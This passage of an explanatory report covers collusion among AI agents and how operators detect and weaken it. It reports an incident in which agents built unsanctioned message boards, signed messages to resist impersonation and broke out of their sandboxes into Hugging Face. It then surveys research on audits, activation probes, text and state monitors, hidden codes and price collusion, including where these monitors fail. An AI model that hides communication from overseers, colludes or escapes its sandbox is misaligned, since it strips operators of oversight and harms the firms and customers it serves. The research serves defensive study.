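Clearing the board did not stop the agents' unsanctioned communication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company erased an earlier board that agents had set up, as a side effect of rebuilding the software service after an outage in early July, and that agents had created another by 8 July. They also exchanged messages through other parts of the service and shared files outside it, although OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the service.

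In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI was not running its monitors for agents' reasoning on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It has since begun to isolate sandboxes more strictly from each other and from the internet.

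Agents on the board also began to authenticate their messages. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, which let others check who had signed a message. They had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. Signatures stop an overseer from posing as a partner only if agents check them, and at least one agent on the board appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

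### What restriction stops, and what it costs

| Kind of coordination | If the operator removes the channel | If the operator narrows the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | Continues | Continues |
| Focal point | Continues | Continues |
| Reaction to visible conduct | Stops, unless agents can infer the conduct another way | Becomes slower or less precise |
| Hidden message | Stops, unless agents have another route | Carries fewer bits, which may still be enough |
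| Open message by an unauthorised route | Stops until agents find another route | Carries less, or takes longer |

It is hard to hide competitors' actions from each other completely. The FCC hid bidders' identities and limited the amounts they could bid, but sellers in an ordinary market can also learn from their own sales. In the simulated market with two firms, if one firm cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66, the other's sales fall by about 40%, a drop it could notice without seeing its rival's price.

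Delaying information weakens the threat of punishment, but a short delay may not be enough. If a firm can respond only *k* periods after its competitor cuts its price, the threat to charge the Nash price from then on still deters the cut as long as

*δᵏ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*).

The gain *g*, the loss *l* and the discount factor *δ* are the same as in the condition without a delay. In the simulated market, the threat works for delays of up to 18 periods.

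Restrictions also hinder honest work. In the experiment with the shared store, making the store private stopped unplanned communication, but it also meant the two dependent tasks could be solved only by luck. OpenAI trains and deploys agents that delegate work to each other, and it does not regard communication between them as a problem in itself. Limiting the number of exchanges can hinder work as much as limiting their content, as it did for the diffusion-model agents that needed one exchange to request a table entry and another to receive it. If the two buyers' firms abolished the lorry note, they would need another way to keep both lorries from arriving at once. A central timetable would do this without giving either agent a choice that could encode a message, but somebody would have to run it.

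Even complete isolation would not stop the buyers from ordering from the same supplier, since copies of a model often make the same choices with no channel between them. Similarly, the OpenAI agent that started the main board was unaware that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier, and two agents later thought of a personal mailbox, apparently independently.

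## What can audits of outcomes and of model internals detect?

An audit of results can detect collusion that continues after an operator has cut the channels between agents. If two buying agents keep choosing a supplier that suits them at their firm's expense, the cost will appear in the accounts, whether they coordinate through a shared policy or a hidden code. The audit can't identify which they used, because both can produce the same choices and the same cost. An auditor with access to the models can also examine what they compute while they work, which might reveal a plan that doesn't appear in any message.

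### Collusion as a loss

Suppose a firm has four purchasing agents, each responsible for one warehouse, and a supplier has enough cheap stock for two orders. The stock saves the firm $10 per order at its two small warehouses and $40 per order at its two large ones. Normally the agents for the large warehouses get it, and the firm saves $80. One week the agents for the small warehouses order first, and the firm saves only $20, a loss of $60.

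One of those agents might have heard about the stock early and told the other in a coded greeting. Both might run on the same model and share a habit of ordering as soon as a price drops. Or each might have misread the rule about which warehouses have priority, in which case poor performance alone caused the loss. The accounts would show the same $60 in all three cases. The firm would have to give one agent the early news at random and see whether the other's orders followed it to find out whether a message was involved.

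Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, turned this kind of loss into a general audit for teams that are supposed to cooperate. The team has a shared objective *F*, which adds up the rewards of all its members. A group of two or more agents counts as collusive if

*F*(normal operation) − *F*(audited choices) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a threshold above zero. The audited choices combine what the suspects did with baseline choices for everyone else, so that the difference comes from the suspects.

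In practice, the reference is the team's performance in normal operation, because language models rarely find the best possible solution. Comparing against this reference removes the loss that the team always suffers because its models are weak, but not the loss from bad luck in a single run or from confusion caused by whatever the auditor changed between the two runs.

A second measure, coalition advantage, shows whether the other agents lose more than the suspects do. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspects. If each suspect could have earned 1 point more and each of the others 4 points more, the advantage is 3. If a weak model gives every agent a regret of 4 points, the advantage is 0, even though the team does badly.

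The second measure matters because some coalitions gain without reducing the total, so an auditor who checked only the total would miss them. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favour themselves. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually came out ahead, but the hospital's overall regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. When such coalitions aimed to cause damage even at their own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3.

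Both measures require the auditor to know which agents to suspect. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs, and the pair with the lowest regret can never have a negative advantage, so an auditor who searches for that pair will almost always find one that appears to have colluded.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues then tested whether agents would collude when given only the opportunity. They gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the others. Each of nineteen models played ten matched pairs of runs, one run with the channel and one without. In a separate condition, the researchers instructed the two agents to maximise their own joint reward.

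Another model read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 transcripts, its ratings matched the consensus of human readers about as well as an individual human's did.

| Change after adding the private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

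The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence, since 9 or 10 would be expected to rise by chance if the channel made no difference. Averaged over all the models, the uninstructed pairs' advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19) and their collusion rating rose by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). The channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, but there was no reliable evidence that it changed their advantage.

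The higher ratings may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one example from the paper, an agent privately messages its partner to claim a task, agree that the partner should take a cheaper one, and suggest that they avoid duplicating work. A good team member might write the same thing in public. Nakamura and colleagues call the phenomenon "unprompted collusion", but accept that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

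One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did gain from the channel. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 across 50 matched pairs of runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model for the longer test after its advantage rose sharply in the first one. The effect was also small compared with the variation between runs. An auditor would need about 93 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so ten pairs per model could easily miss it.

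Agents also planned collusion that they did not carry out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Copies of Kimi K2 agreed to favour themselves but gained little, even when they could choose first and had better options. In other runs, colluders who tried to push the rest of the team aside both went for the same attractive task and got in each other's way. Copies of a model often have this difficulty when they need to choose differently.

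A monitor that read only the text would flag these plans, while an audit of results would find little wrong. The opposite case, in which a pair gains an advantage while its messages look innocent, is harder to interpret. The pair might share a policy, use a code or just be lucky, and neither the advantage nor the rating shows which.

When messages are readable, acting on them can reduce the advantage agents gain by colluding. Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private channel of pairs of agents instructed to collude and post any collusive plans where the whole team could see them. This reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 matched pairs of runs with GPT-5.4 mini.

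### Reading a model's internal state

An outside auditor may have no evidence of either the plan or its result, for example when a coalition hides its messages and its scheme fails. Researchers have therefore tried to detect collusion from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers.

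To train one, researchers collect activations from agents that they know to be colluding and agents that they know to be honest. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the direction *d* that best separates the two groups. An agent with activations *z* gets the score

*s* = *z* · *d*,

which measures how far its internal state lies in the colluders' direction.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for such probes. In its main part, four agents discuss a decision and then vote. In half of the runs, two of them have secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel in which to plan. The 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, and the researchers always tested a probe on a field left out of its training data.

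Rose and colleagues tried five methods of scoring a group of agents for collusion. One gives the group the score of its most suspicious member, so if four agents score 3.1, 2.7, 0.2 and −0.4, the group scores 3.1. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.9 − (−0.1), or 3.0. This method suits groups with exactly two colluders. A third ignores the learned direction and compares the agents' activations with each other.

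They then applied the probes, without retraining, to two new settings. One had six other kinds of task, including sabotaging code reviews and manipulating a share price. The other was a blackjack game in which one player counted cards and passed the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. In each of 20 colluding games, the agents used a new code they had agreed on in private.

The table gives the AUROC for telling colluding runs from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance. Each range goes from the worst of the five methods to the best.

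| Model | Committee votes | Six new kinds of task | Coded blackjack signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best method detected the coded signals almost perfectly in every model. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games from the transcripts, even when given examples of collusion. But no single method was best everywhere, and an operator has to choose one before knowing which will work. The best AUROC on the new tasks also fell from 0.88 to 0.64 when the two colluders were among eight Qwen agents instead of four, although detection of the blackjack signals stayed near perfect.

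### From a ranking to an alarm

AUROC describes how well a detector ranks cases, but an operator has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more colluding runs but also flags more honest ones. Researchers therefore fix the false-alarm rate, the share of honest runs that the detector flags, and report how many colluding runs it catches at that rate.

On the six new kinds of task, one method achieved an AUROC of 0.92 with Llama-3.1 70B but caught only 38% of the colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

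Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high if collusion is rare. Suppose an operator monitors 100,000 conversations and one in 1,000 is collusive. The detector would catch 38 of the 100 collusive conversations and flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

The 38% is uncertain because the new tasks included only 36 honest runs. One false alarm among them is a rate of nearly 3%, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows none. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) makes this point about NARCBench and presents a larger benchmark built to test probes more strictly.

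### Scoring before the vote

Mohsin and Rahman reused the 50 committee scenarios but varied the group size from three to eight agents and the number of colluders from one to all but one. The agents, all copies of Qwen3-14B, discussed each case for four rounds before voting. In 412 of 1,000 attempts, every colluder voted for the option the group chose, and the researchers counted these attempts as successes.

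This definition makes successful collusion very easy to detect after the vote. A rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990, because members of honest groups seldom vote for that option. The rule uses no information about the models, and it detects nothing before the vote. The AUROC of language models that judged the transcripts was also lower before the vote, at 0.67 compared with 0.97 after it.

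A detector that needs the vote is also too late to prevent the harm, so Mohsin and Rahman score every attempt before the vote, including those that later fail. They write that NARCBench, the benchmark by Rose and colleagues, scores its committee runs after the vote. But the current paper by Rose and colleagues describes averaging activations over three rounds of public messages, so it isn't clear how much the vote could have helped their probes. NARCBench does keep only the runs in which both colluders coordinated and carried out the plan.

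The agents' public messages may also contain little evidence of collusion before the vote. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman gave a classifier every agent's public position in every round, and it caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while their best probe caught 86%.

### The instruction and the decision

The 86% is a less clear success than it looks, because every colluder in the earlier tests had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could score well by detecting that instruction, whatever the agent decided to do about it.

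To separate colluding from being asked to collude, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, along with a note that they had decided not to take part. A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not tell these refusers from colluders. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. AcMAS, another published detector, flags agents whose internal state departs from normal. Their rebuilt version of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents with no extra instruction.

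The researchers then trained their best probe with refusers among the honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but it might have done so by detecting the refusers' extra note. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the model's input, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In further tests with two other models and a code-review task, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.80 after the same removal, so the probe was picking up something besides the instruction.

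The removal test gives the probe unfamiliar text, which could itself lower the probe's score. But the probe also flagged 59% of the colluding runs in which the agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the chosen option. When it ran as a live alarm, it usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived.

Mohsin and Rahman trained a third probe to separate agents that joined in collusion from agents that refused. All the agents received the collusion instruction but could choose whether to follow it; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Because both groups had the instruction, the probe can't rely on it to tell them apart.

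| Agents that the probe had to separate | Best probe | Free-choice probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same agents, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joiners and refusers with the same prompt | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a trained-in collusive goal and agents trained on honest replies | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The 0.73 suggests that the activations contain some information about the decision, but not enough for a practical alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the free-choice probe caught at most 45% of attempts. Its worst errors were false alarms on honest agents that had agreed in private to check the evidence together. Training it on more examples did not help.

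For the last row, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model's weights, so no prompt mentioned it. They trained one version on the replies of colluders and another on the replies of honest agents who had also worked together, then gave both the same honest instructions. In a pilot, the first version voted 96% of the time for the option that the evidence didn't support, and the second never did. The best probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, although it hadn't been trained on any agent with a trained-in goal. Its AUROC was still 0.991 on messages written before any member of the group had argued for that option in public.

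The probes were less good at raising alarms than at ranking groups. At the threshold set on the earlier runs, the best probe caught every group with the trained-in goal but also flagged 21% of the groups trained on honest replies. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14%. The probes might also have responded to some other trace of the colluders' replies, such as their tone. The test covered only ten scenarios.

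Mohsin and Rahman think that their best probe mostly recognises an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused. Erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations lowered their success rate from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not, so the probe's direction seems to play some part in carrying out the plan. But finding a goal inside one agent doesn't show that it has a partner. Probes that used deeper layers of the model flagged nearly every agent told to deceive the committee on its own.

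### Collusion that nobody requested

Rose and colleagues also tried their Qwen3 32B probes on a task by Shi and colleagues in which agents can come to collude without being told to. Two agents check each other's work, but a limit on message length prevents them from sending enough for a proper check. They approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. The five detection methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them did no better than guessing.

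The agents stated their collusion explicitly in only 2 of those 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues say further work is needed to tell deliberate collusion from poor judgement. Each agent might have approved the work out of carelessness, and an audit of results would count that as a loss too.

Mohsin and Rahman tested their best probe of model internals on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, and it scored 0.50. A simple word-count classifier scored 0.89 because the agents in those episodes discussed their collusion openly. When agents don't hide their collusion, reading their messages can detect it better than probing the model's internals.

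### Agents that exchange internal states

Some agents send each other internal states instead of text, so an overseer has no message to read. *Beyond the Transcript* (August 2026) tests a monitor for such exchanges in a simulated auction where a cartel tries to keep bids low. The monitor learns only from harmless exchanges, since future codes may not resemble known ones.

It works in three stages. The first measures how unusual a private state is compared with harmless ones. The second measures how far the receiver's bid probabilities have shifted towards low bids, compared with a matched control run. The third looks for internal features that rarely or never appear in harmless exchanges. An exchange moves to the next stage only if the current one flags it, so a strange but harmless state shouldn't cause an alarm.

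The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when sender and receiver ran on the same model, and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. Different models represent information differently, so the system has to translate a state before the receiver can use it. Three translation methods gave similar results, between 0.851 and 0.857. Switching to different models lowered the third stage's score the most, from 0.78 to 0.63.

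Half of the collusive conditions put the cartel's plan in public text while the private state stayed ordinary, so the 0.993 doesn't measure only how well the monitor detects private codes. For three of the four models, the first stage scored 0.75, which is what it would get by detecting every private code and guessing on an equal number of text cases.

The attack was also simpler than a real one might be. The researchers designed a fixed code that pushed the receiver towards low bids, and told the receiver that a private state would follow and that it should infer the sender's intent. The monitor checked only the cartel's scheduled exchanges, at most 20 per run, although 100 bidders form 9,900 possible sender–receiver pairs. An operator who didn't know which pairs to check might have to monitor many more exchanges.

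Much of the evidence comes from the matched control run, in which the operator blocks the private state or replaces it with a harmless one. In tests with 25 to 100 bidders, the second stage alone scored 1.00 in every setting, while the full monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.00. An operator that hosts both agents might be able to replay their decisions this way, but one that only observes a market could not.

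### Access and coverage

| Method | What the auditor needs | Could it notice coordination without messages? | Agents in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and coalition advantage | The team's objective, everyone's choices and a list of suspects | Yes, if the reference run is free of it | Told to collude, or given a private channel |
| Reading messages for collusion | The messages | Only if agents write about their plans | Told to collude, or given a private channel |
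| Activation probe | The internal state of every agent | Possibly, but nobody has shown it | Mostly told to collude, with some free choices, trained-in goals and unrequested collusion |
| Monitor for exchanged states | Internal states and matched control runs | No, because it examines an exchange | Given a private channel and a ready-made code |

An audit of results requires no access to the models, so it is the most practical choice for an operator that uses commercial models. If the two buyers belong to different firms but run on the same provider's model, the provider could probe both agents, but neither firm could probe the other's. Rose and colleagues note that firms running open-weight models have the access needed to probe their own agents.

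An audit that uses normal operation as its reference can miss tacit coordination. Suppose the firm's four purchasing agents are copies of one model and always choose the same supplier. They also do this in the reference run, so the measured loss is zero. The auditor needs a reference without the shared habit, such as a team of different models or a calculated best plan. Even then, a loss wouldn't show whether the agents would punish a member that stopped cooperating. The auditor can test for that by forcing one agent to deviate.

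Training data for probes that detect tacit coordination is hard to find. Rose and colleagues define collusion as requiring communication, so NARCBench contains no examples of harmful coordination without communication. Mohsin and Rahman call one group "tacit", but it consists of honest agents that openly prefer one option, and the probe learns not to flag them. A probe might detect a pricing agent working out how to avoid a price war, but it would have less to detect in an agent that simply charges twice its cost out of habit.

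A probe also can't show that an agent's words carried a secret to a partner. To show that, an auditor still needs to vary the secret or measure the steganographic gap between the suspected receiver and a sentinel.

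## What weakens coordination that uses no messages?

If a firm's purchasing agents keep choosing the same expensive supplier without exchanging messages, the firm has no messages to paraphrase or block. It can still change the agents' models, inputs, incentives, or view of each other. Which change helps depends on why the agents' choices align.

| Change | What it breaks | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
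| Different models | A policy that copies of one model share | Habits that different models have in common |
| Separate random draws | Matches that come from a shared policy or focal point | High prices that a threat of punishment sustains |
| Different inputs | Focal points and rules that depend on a common cue | Rules that don't use that cue |
| Less visibility of competitors' conduct | Reactions and punishments | Shared policies, focal points and fixed habits |
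| Changed incentives | Coordination that agents give up when it stops paying | Habits that don't respond to profit |

### Sellers that differ

A threat of punishment sustains high prices only if every seller gives enough weight to later profit. In the simulated market with two sellers, each needs a discount factor of at least about 0.4. A single seller that counts only the current period's profit should therefore end the arrangement.

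Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in the same market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones a factor of 0. The researchers also varied the number of sellers and their data, algorithms and model size, and ran each set-up ten times. A run ended when the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

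| Sellers | Price | Rise above $1.47 | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 0.00 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Two patient, only one sees the other's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| One language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |
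| Two patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 0.42 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 0.26 |

The last column uses the competitive and monopoly prices that the demand formula gives for each row's number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues instead compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which makes the larger markets look more competitive than they were. With five sellers, the competitive price is about $1.31, so their lowest price was still about 15% above the competitive level. Three sellers charged the monopoly price for a market of three.

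Mixing patient and impatient sellers lowered prices but did not make them fully competitive. In a typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60, which is still above the most profitable immediate reply to $1.65, about $1.55. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly lowered the price. The larger model held a steady high price and the smaller one learned to follow it, though they took more than twice as long to settle as two large models.

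In a check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs of each set-up, two patient sellers charged an average of $2.31. Making one of them impatient lowered the average to $2.00, and hiding one seller's prices from the other lowered it to $2.09. Both averages are still above the monopoly price of $1.92, so considerable collusion can survive either change. Two impatient sellers charged only $1.05, far below the price that maximises current profit, so the instruction to be impatient changed more than how far ahead they looked.

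The language model and the Q-learner never settled on a stable high price, because the Q-learner didn't respond to the model's attempts to hold one. But in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price one step after a period with sales and lowered it one step after a period without. From the third period, the language model matched the program's price exactly. Both therefore kept selling, and by period 21 they had reached the highest price allowed. This was a single run, but it shows that two sellers can reach high prices without sharing an algorithm.

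### Different models with similar habits

Models from different developers can also react alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference.

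As with correlated forecasters, this limits what an operator can gain by adding more agents. If the remainders have variance *σ²* and an average correlation of *ρ* between agents, the variance of their average can't fall below *ρσ²*. Ross and colleagues estimated *σ²* at 0.021 and *ρσ²* at 0.010, so about half of a single model's variance would remain no matter how many agents traded.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence for a link with capability than 21 independent observations would be, because they all come from the same seven models. The scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' opinions, so two models that responded sensibly to the same trend would have correlated remainders without sharing any mistake.

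Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. When the signal of the asset's value was accurate, prices tracked that value better as the copies' share of traders grew. They then gave every agent the same misleading commentary, claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of copies, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

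In theory, mixing model families removes errors specific to one family, but not errors that come from commentary all the agents read. Giving agents separate news sources would address the shared commentary directly. The simulations tested neither remedy, since each market contained only one model family and every agent in a market read the same commentary.

### Why "choose independently" may not work

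An operator who wants copies of a model to spread out can tell them to choose at random, but *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how this can fail.

They put agents in groups of four. Each agent decided whether to take part in an activity, without communicating, and the group's goal was for one third of its members to take part. If a fraction *f* took part, the group's loss was (*f* − 1/3)². Four agents that each take part with probability 1/3, independently of the others, have an average loss of about 0.056. If all four always make the same choice, and take part a third of the time, the average loss is

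1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.222.

Each agent's prompt also contained an identifier, a long code like those software uses to label records. Without being told to, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When every agent had its own random identifier, this rule worked well, and the average loss was close to that of independent choices.

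When all four agents saw the same identifier, the rule gave them the same answer. All four GPT-6 Sol agents made the same choice in 91% of groups, compared with the 19% expected if they had chosen independently. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 88% and 22%. Losses rose to 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, worse than if no agent had taken part. The average participation rate stayed about the same, so an operator who checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

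The researchers then told each agent to take part with probability 1/3, independently of the others. With a shared identifier, GPT-6 Sol groups were still unanimous 61% of the time (18% expected), and Gemini groups 69% of the time (40% expected). Without an identifier or an instruction to randomise, GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the expected 33%, so identical prompts were not the only cause. The agents needed some source of variation, and the shared identifier gave them all the same one.

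Giving each agent a different identifier doesn't always weaken coordination. Some identifiers begin with their creation time. When Ezaki and colleagues used four that a computer could have created within the same millisecond, all four fell in the lowest third of the range, and agents of both models took part more than 90% of the time. Changing the model may not weaken coordination either. Given the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% by chance, though the researchers did not test groups that mixed models.

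A more reliable remedy is to have ordinary software draw a separate random number for each agent. In all 768 answers in the group task, agents with private random numbers took part exactly when their number was below 1/3. In a related task, four models had to pick about 1% of customer requests at random and send them to a human reviewer. Each model followed the random numbers it received in at least 1,004 of 1,008 answers. Only six of those numbers meant that a request should go to the reviewer, so the test doesn't establish how reliably the models handle rare events.

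Without the random numbers, GPT-6 Sol selected 17 of the 18 requests whose identifiers were in the lowest 1% of the range, and none of the other 990. It came close to the target rate, but anyone who knew the rule and could choose a request's identifier could have avoided review.

The two buyers could have the same problem. If both see the same listing number in the marketplace, an instruction to pick one of four suppliers at random may send them to the same supplier every week. Separate random draws would avoid this.

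### Hiding competitors' prices

A seller can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice. If it notices each cut with probability *ρ*, Keppo and colleagues show that the threat deters cheating only when

*δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *ρl*),

where *δ*, *g* and *l* are again the discount factor, the gain from cheating and the later loss. In the two-seller market, a drop in *ρ* from 1 to 0.5 raises the required discount factor from about 0.4 to 0.57. For sellers with a discount factor of 0.95, the threat still works unless *ρ* falls below about 3.5%.

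When one seller couldn't see the other's prices, it still saw its own sales, which drop sharply when a competitor undercuts it. Undetected cheating is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall in price from $1.80 to $1.58. The agents' written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the two sellers never established a high price to defend. In a typical run, the seller without the data held its price at $1.60 and did not follow when the other tried charging more. The other seller then settled at $1.55 and took some of its customers.

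Bichler and colleagues tested visibility more directly. They began with language models that saw every past price and charged well above the competitive level. The two single changes that lowered prices most were hiding the competitor's price and replacing the detailed history with a summary. Making both changes together lowered prices substantially. Prices stayed high when the models gave probabilities over possible prices instead of a single price. The agents discussed the competitor in 96% to 99% of their written explanations when they had full histories and visible prices, and in 3% to 6% when they had neither. The researchers ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

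Hiding a competitor's prices from only one seller may not be enough to bring prices down to cost. In some mixed markets, the agent that saw its competitor's prices kept its own high, while the other learned from its sales to charge slightly less, and both agents' prices stayed above cost.

Hiding prices can also slow competition between older algorithms. An algorithm that knows the demand formula and sees its competitor's price can calculate what each other price it could have charged would have earned. In tests, prices became competitive within 10,000 periods when both algorithms could do this, while pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 periods.

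Sellers can usually look up the prices competitors show to customers, so restricting private data is more practical. Keppo and colleagues point to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which addressed the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing software.

### Making high prices less profitable

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three interventions on two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. The experiment used the two instructions from Fish and colleagues' study, one stressing profitability and the other mentioning that undercutting increases sales volume. Each version had seven runs of 300 periods.

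| Intervention | Price index, profitability instruction | Price index, undercutting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Deduction for expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning in the prompt had no effect on profits. The deduction for damages lowered the profit shown to each seller, with no explanation. It equaled a probability of detection, which rose with sustained high prices, times a running total of the seller's past overcharges.

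If both sellers stay at the monopoly price, each earns 0.337 per potential customer before the deduction. Under Garra's settings, the probability of detection is 0.66 and the running total levels off at about 0.247, so the deduction is about 0.163. That leaves each seller with 0.174, less than the 0.223 it would earn at the competitive price. The agents lowered their prices, although Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they knew about the regulator.

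To calculate this deduction, a regulator needs to know the competitive price, which requires good information about costs and demand. Garra chose the strength of the penalty by judgement, so a stronger or weaker penalty could work better or worse.

The third seller charged between $1.43 and $1.52 and did not react to the others. It lowered the competitive price for the other two to about $1.39, and they charged $1.33 when given the profitability instruction. This intervention had the largest effect, but it requires a real business that can supply customers. It also adds ordinary competition, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from disrupting coordination. Prices below the competitive level may also be undesirable because they could drive out sellers that customers need.

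Written bans on collusion have had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5 Mini sellers to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, close to cost. But *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents in the market it studied showed more signs of collusion with a ban than without one.

In that market, two firms decided how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one good. The researchers scored every run from 0 to 4, according to how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level. Three of the six pairings they tested matched a model with itself, and the other three matched models from different developers. They ran 90 trials under each set of rules.

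| Rules | Average score | Runs with the most severe score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Public rules with penalties | 1.82 | 6% |

A program enforced the public rules by checking the firms' output against fixed limits. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could reduce their penalties by returning to more competitive behaviour. Both firms received a notice of their status every round.

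The design is meant to make the expected penalty, *pS*, at least as large as the extra profit from collusion, Δ*π*. Here *p* is the probability that a violation is penalized, and *S* is the size of the penalty. If collusion adds $150 a round and is penalized half the time, the penalty has to be at least $300.

The penalties worked through enforcement as well as threat. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms' total profit was 16% lower than without rules, but this may reflect the fines as well as stronger competition. The program also penalised some of the features that determined the score, so firms could have lowered their scores by staying within the limits while colluding in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed limits.

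Pairing models from different developers did not weaken coordination in this experiment. Without rules, mixed pairs scored 3.22 on average, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

### Habit and useful cooperation

Tran and Yu argue that prices agents keep high through punishment need a different remedy from prices that are high because agents misread the market. For example, hiding a competitor's price would not change what an agent charges if it always charges twice its cost.

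Giving future profit less weight in agents' objectives may not change a habit either. In Tran and Yu's pricing and trading experiments, agents trained against copies of themselves learned much the same fixed rules whether their objective included later profit or only profit in the current period.

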